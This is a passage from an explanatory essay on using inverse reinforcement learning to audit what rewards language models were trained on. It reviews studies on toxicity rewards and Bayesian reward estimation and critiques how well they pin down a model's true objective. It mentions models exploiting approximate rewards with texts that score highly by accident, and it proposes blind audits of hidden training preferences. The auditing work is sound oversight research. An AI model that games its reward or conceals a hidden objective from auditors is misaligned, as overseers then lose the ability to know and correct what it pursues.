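
which has the same form as the strategy of the worms on the temperature gradient. It follows that, for two answers to the same question,

r(A) − r(B) = c [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ]

If training raised the probability of answer A from 1% to 4% and lowered that of B from 2% to 1%, the reward for A was higher than the reward for B by c × log 8, or about 2.1c. But real training stops short of the optimum, and an outsider may not have access to the earlier model.

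Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, worked from the models' texts instead. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then inferred a reward by fitting a weighted sum of a model's internal values to score non-toxic text above toxic text. The inferred rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. When they retrained models with these rewards, the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model's fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, about the same as under the original reward.

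These are good results for training but weaker evidence about what the models had learned to pursue. The inferred rewards labelled sentences slightly more accurately than the original reward did, so they can't have been exact copies of it. The researchers had also sorted the training sentences into toxic and non-toxic, which guided the program towards a reward based on toxicity. An examiner can use the method to check whether a model's training discouraged toxicity, but one who didn't suspect toxicity would not have chosen those sentences.

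Different rewards fitted the data about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues show eight rewards from 60 rounds of fitting that classified sentences with similar success but differed in how strongly they rewarded good text or penalised bad text. They see this variety as a strength that reflects how human preferences vary. But all eight came from fitting one model, whose own reward came from a single classifier, so the variety is better explained by the ambiguity of IRL than by differences between people.

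Several of the same researchers addressed this ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) by estimating a probability distribution over rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir did. They paired each answer from the trained model with the original model's answer to the same prompt and assumed that the trained model's answer usually had the higher reward. They added the data in five rounds, and the distribution after each round became the starting point for the next. Their models had up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

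Their most useful finding is that training a model on a poorly determined reward can make its writing worse. With the average reward from the first round, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to avoid toxic words by losing the topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and reduced toxicity about as much as it did with the original reward. An apprentice can use almost any reward that fits the expert's behaviour, as long as its environment stays the same. A language model can go wrong more easily, because training on an approximate reward leads it to try texts unlike any in the data, and some of those texts may receive a high reward by accident.

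The successful retraining is strong evidence that the reward works for training. Bou and colleagues also take it as strong evidence that they recovered the model's true objective, but many different rewards could do the same job in training. Their uncertainty estimates don't rule out these other rewards, because the method approximates the uncertainty about each weight separately. The rat's left turn, for example, fits any combination in which 0.9 times the food reward plus the turn reward equals 9. If either reward is held fixed, the other can hardly vary, so this kind of approximation would make both seem precisely known when neither is.

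They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and how unusual the text is. Much of this follows from the formula, because when a reward is a weighted sum with uncertain weights, its uncertainty grows as the features move away from their average values. High uncertainty still tells an auditor to trust the reward less on unfamiliar text, but low uncertainty on familiar text doesn't show that the reward is right.

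A stricter test would hide the training reward from the auditors. One team could train models on different rewards, including some that are hard to guess, such as a slight preference for answers that mention a particular company. The auditors would then describe each reward and predict how the model would answer new kinds of questions. Unlike biologists studying a mouse, the first team could compare these descriptions with the actual rewards.
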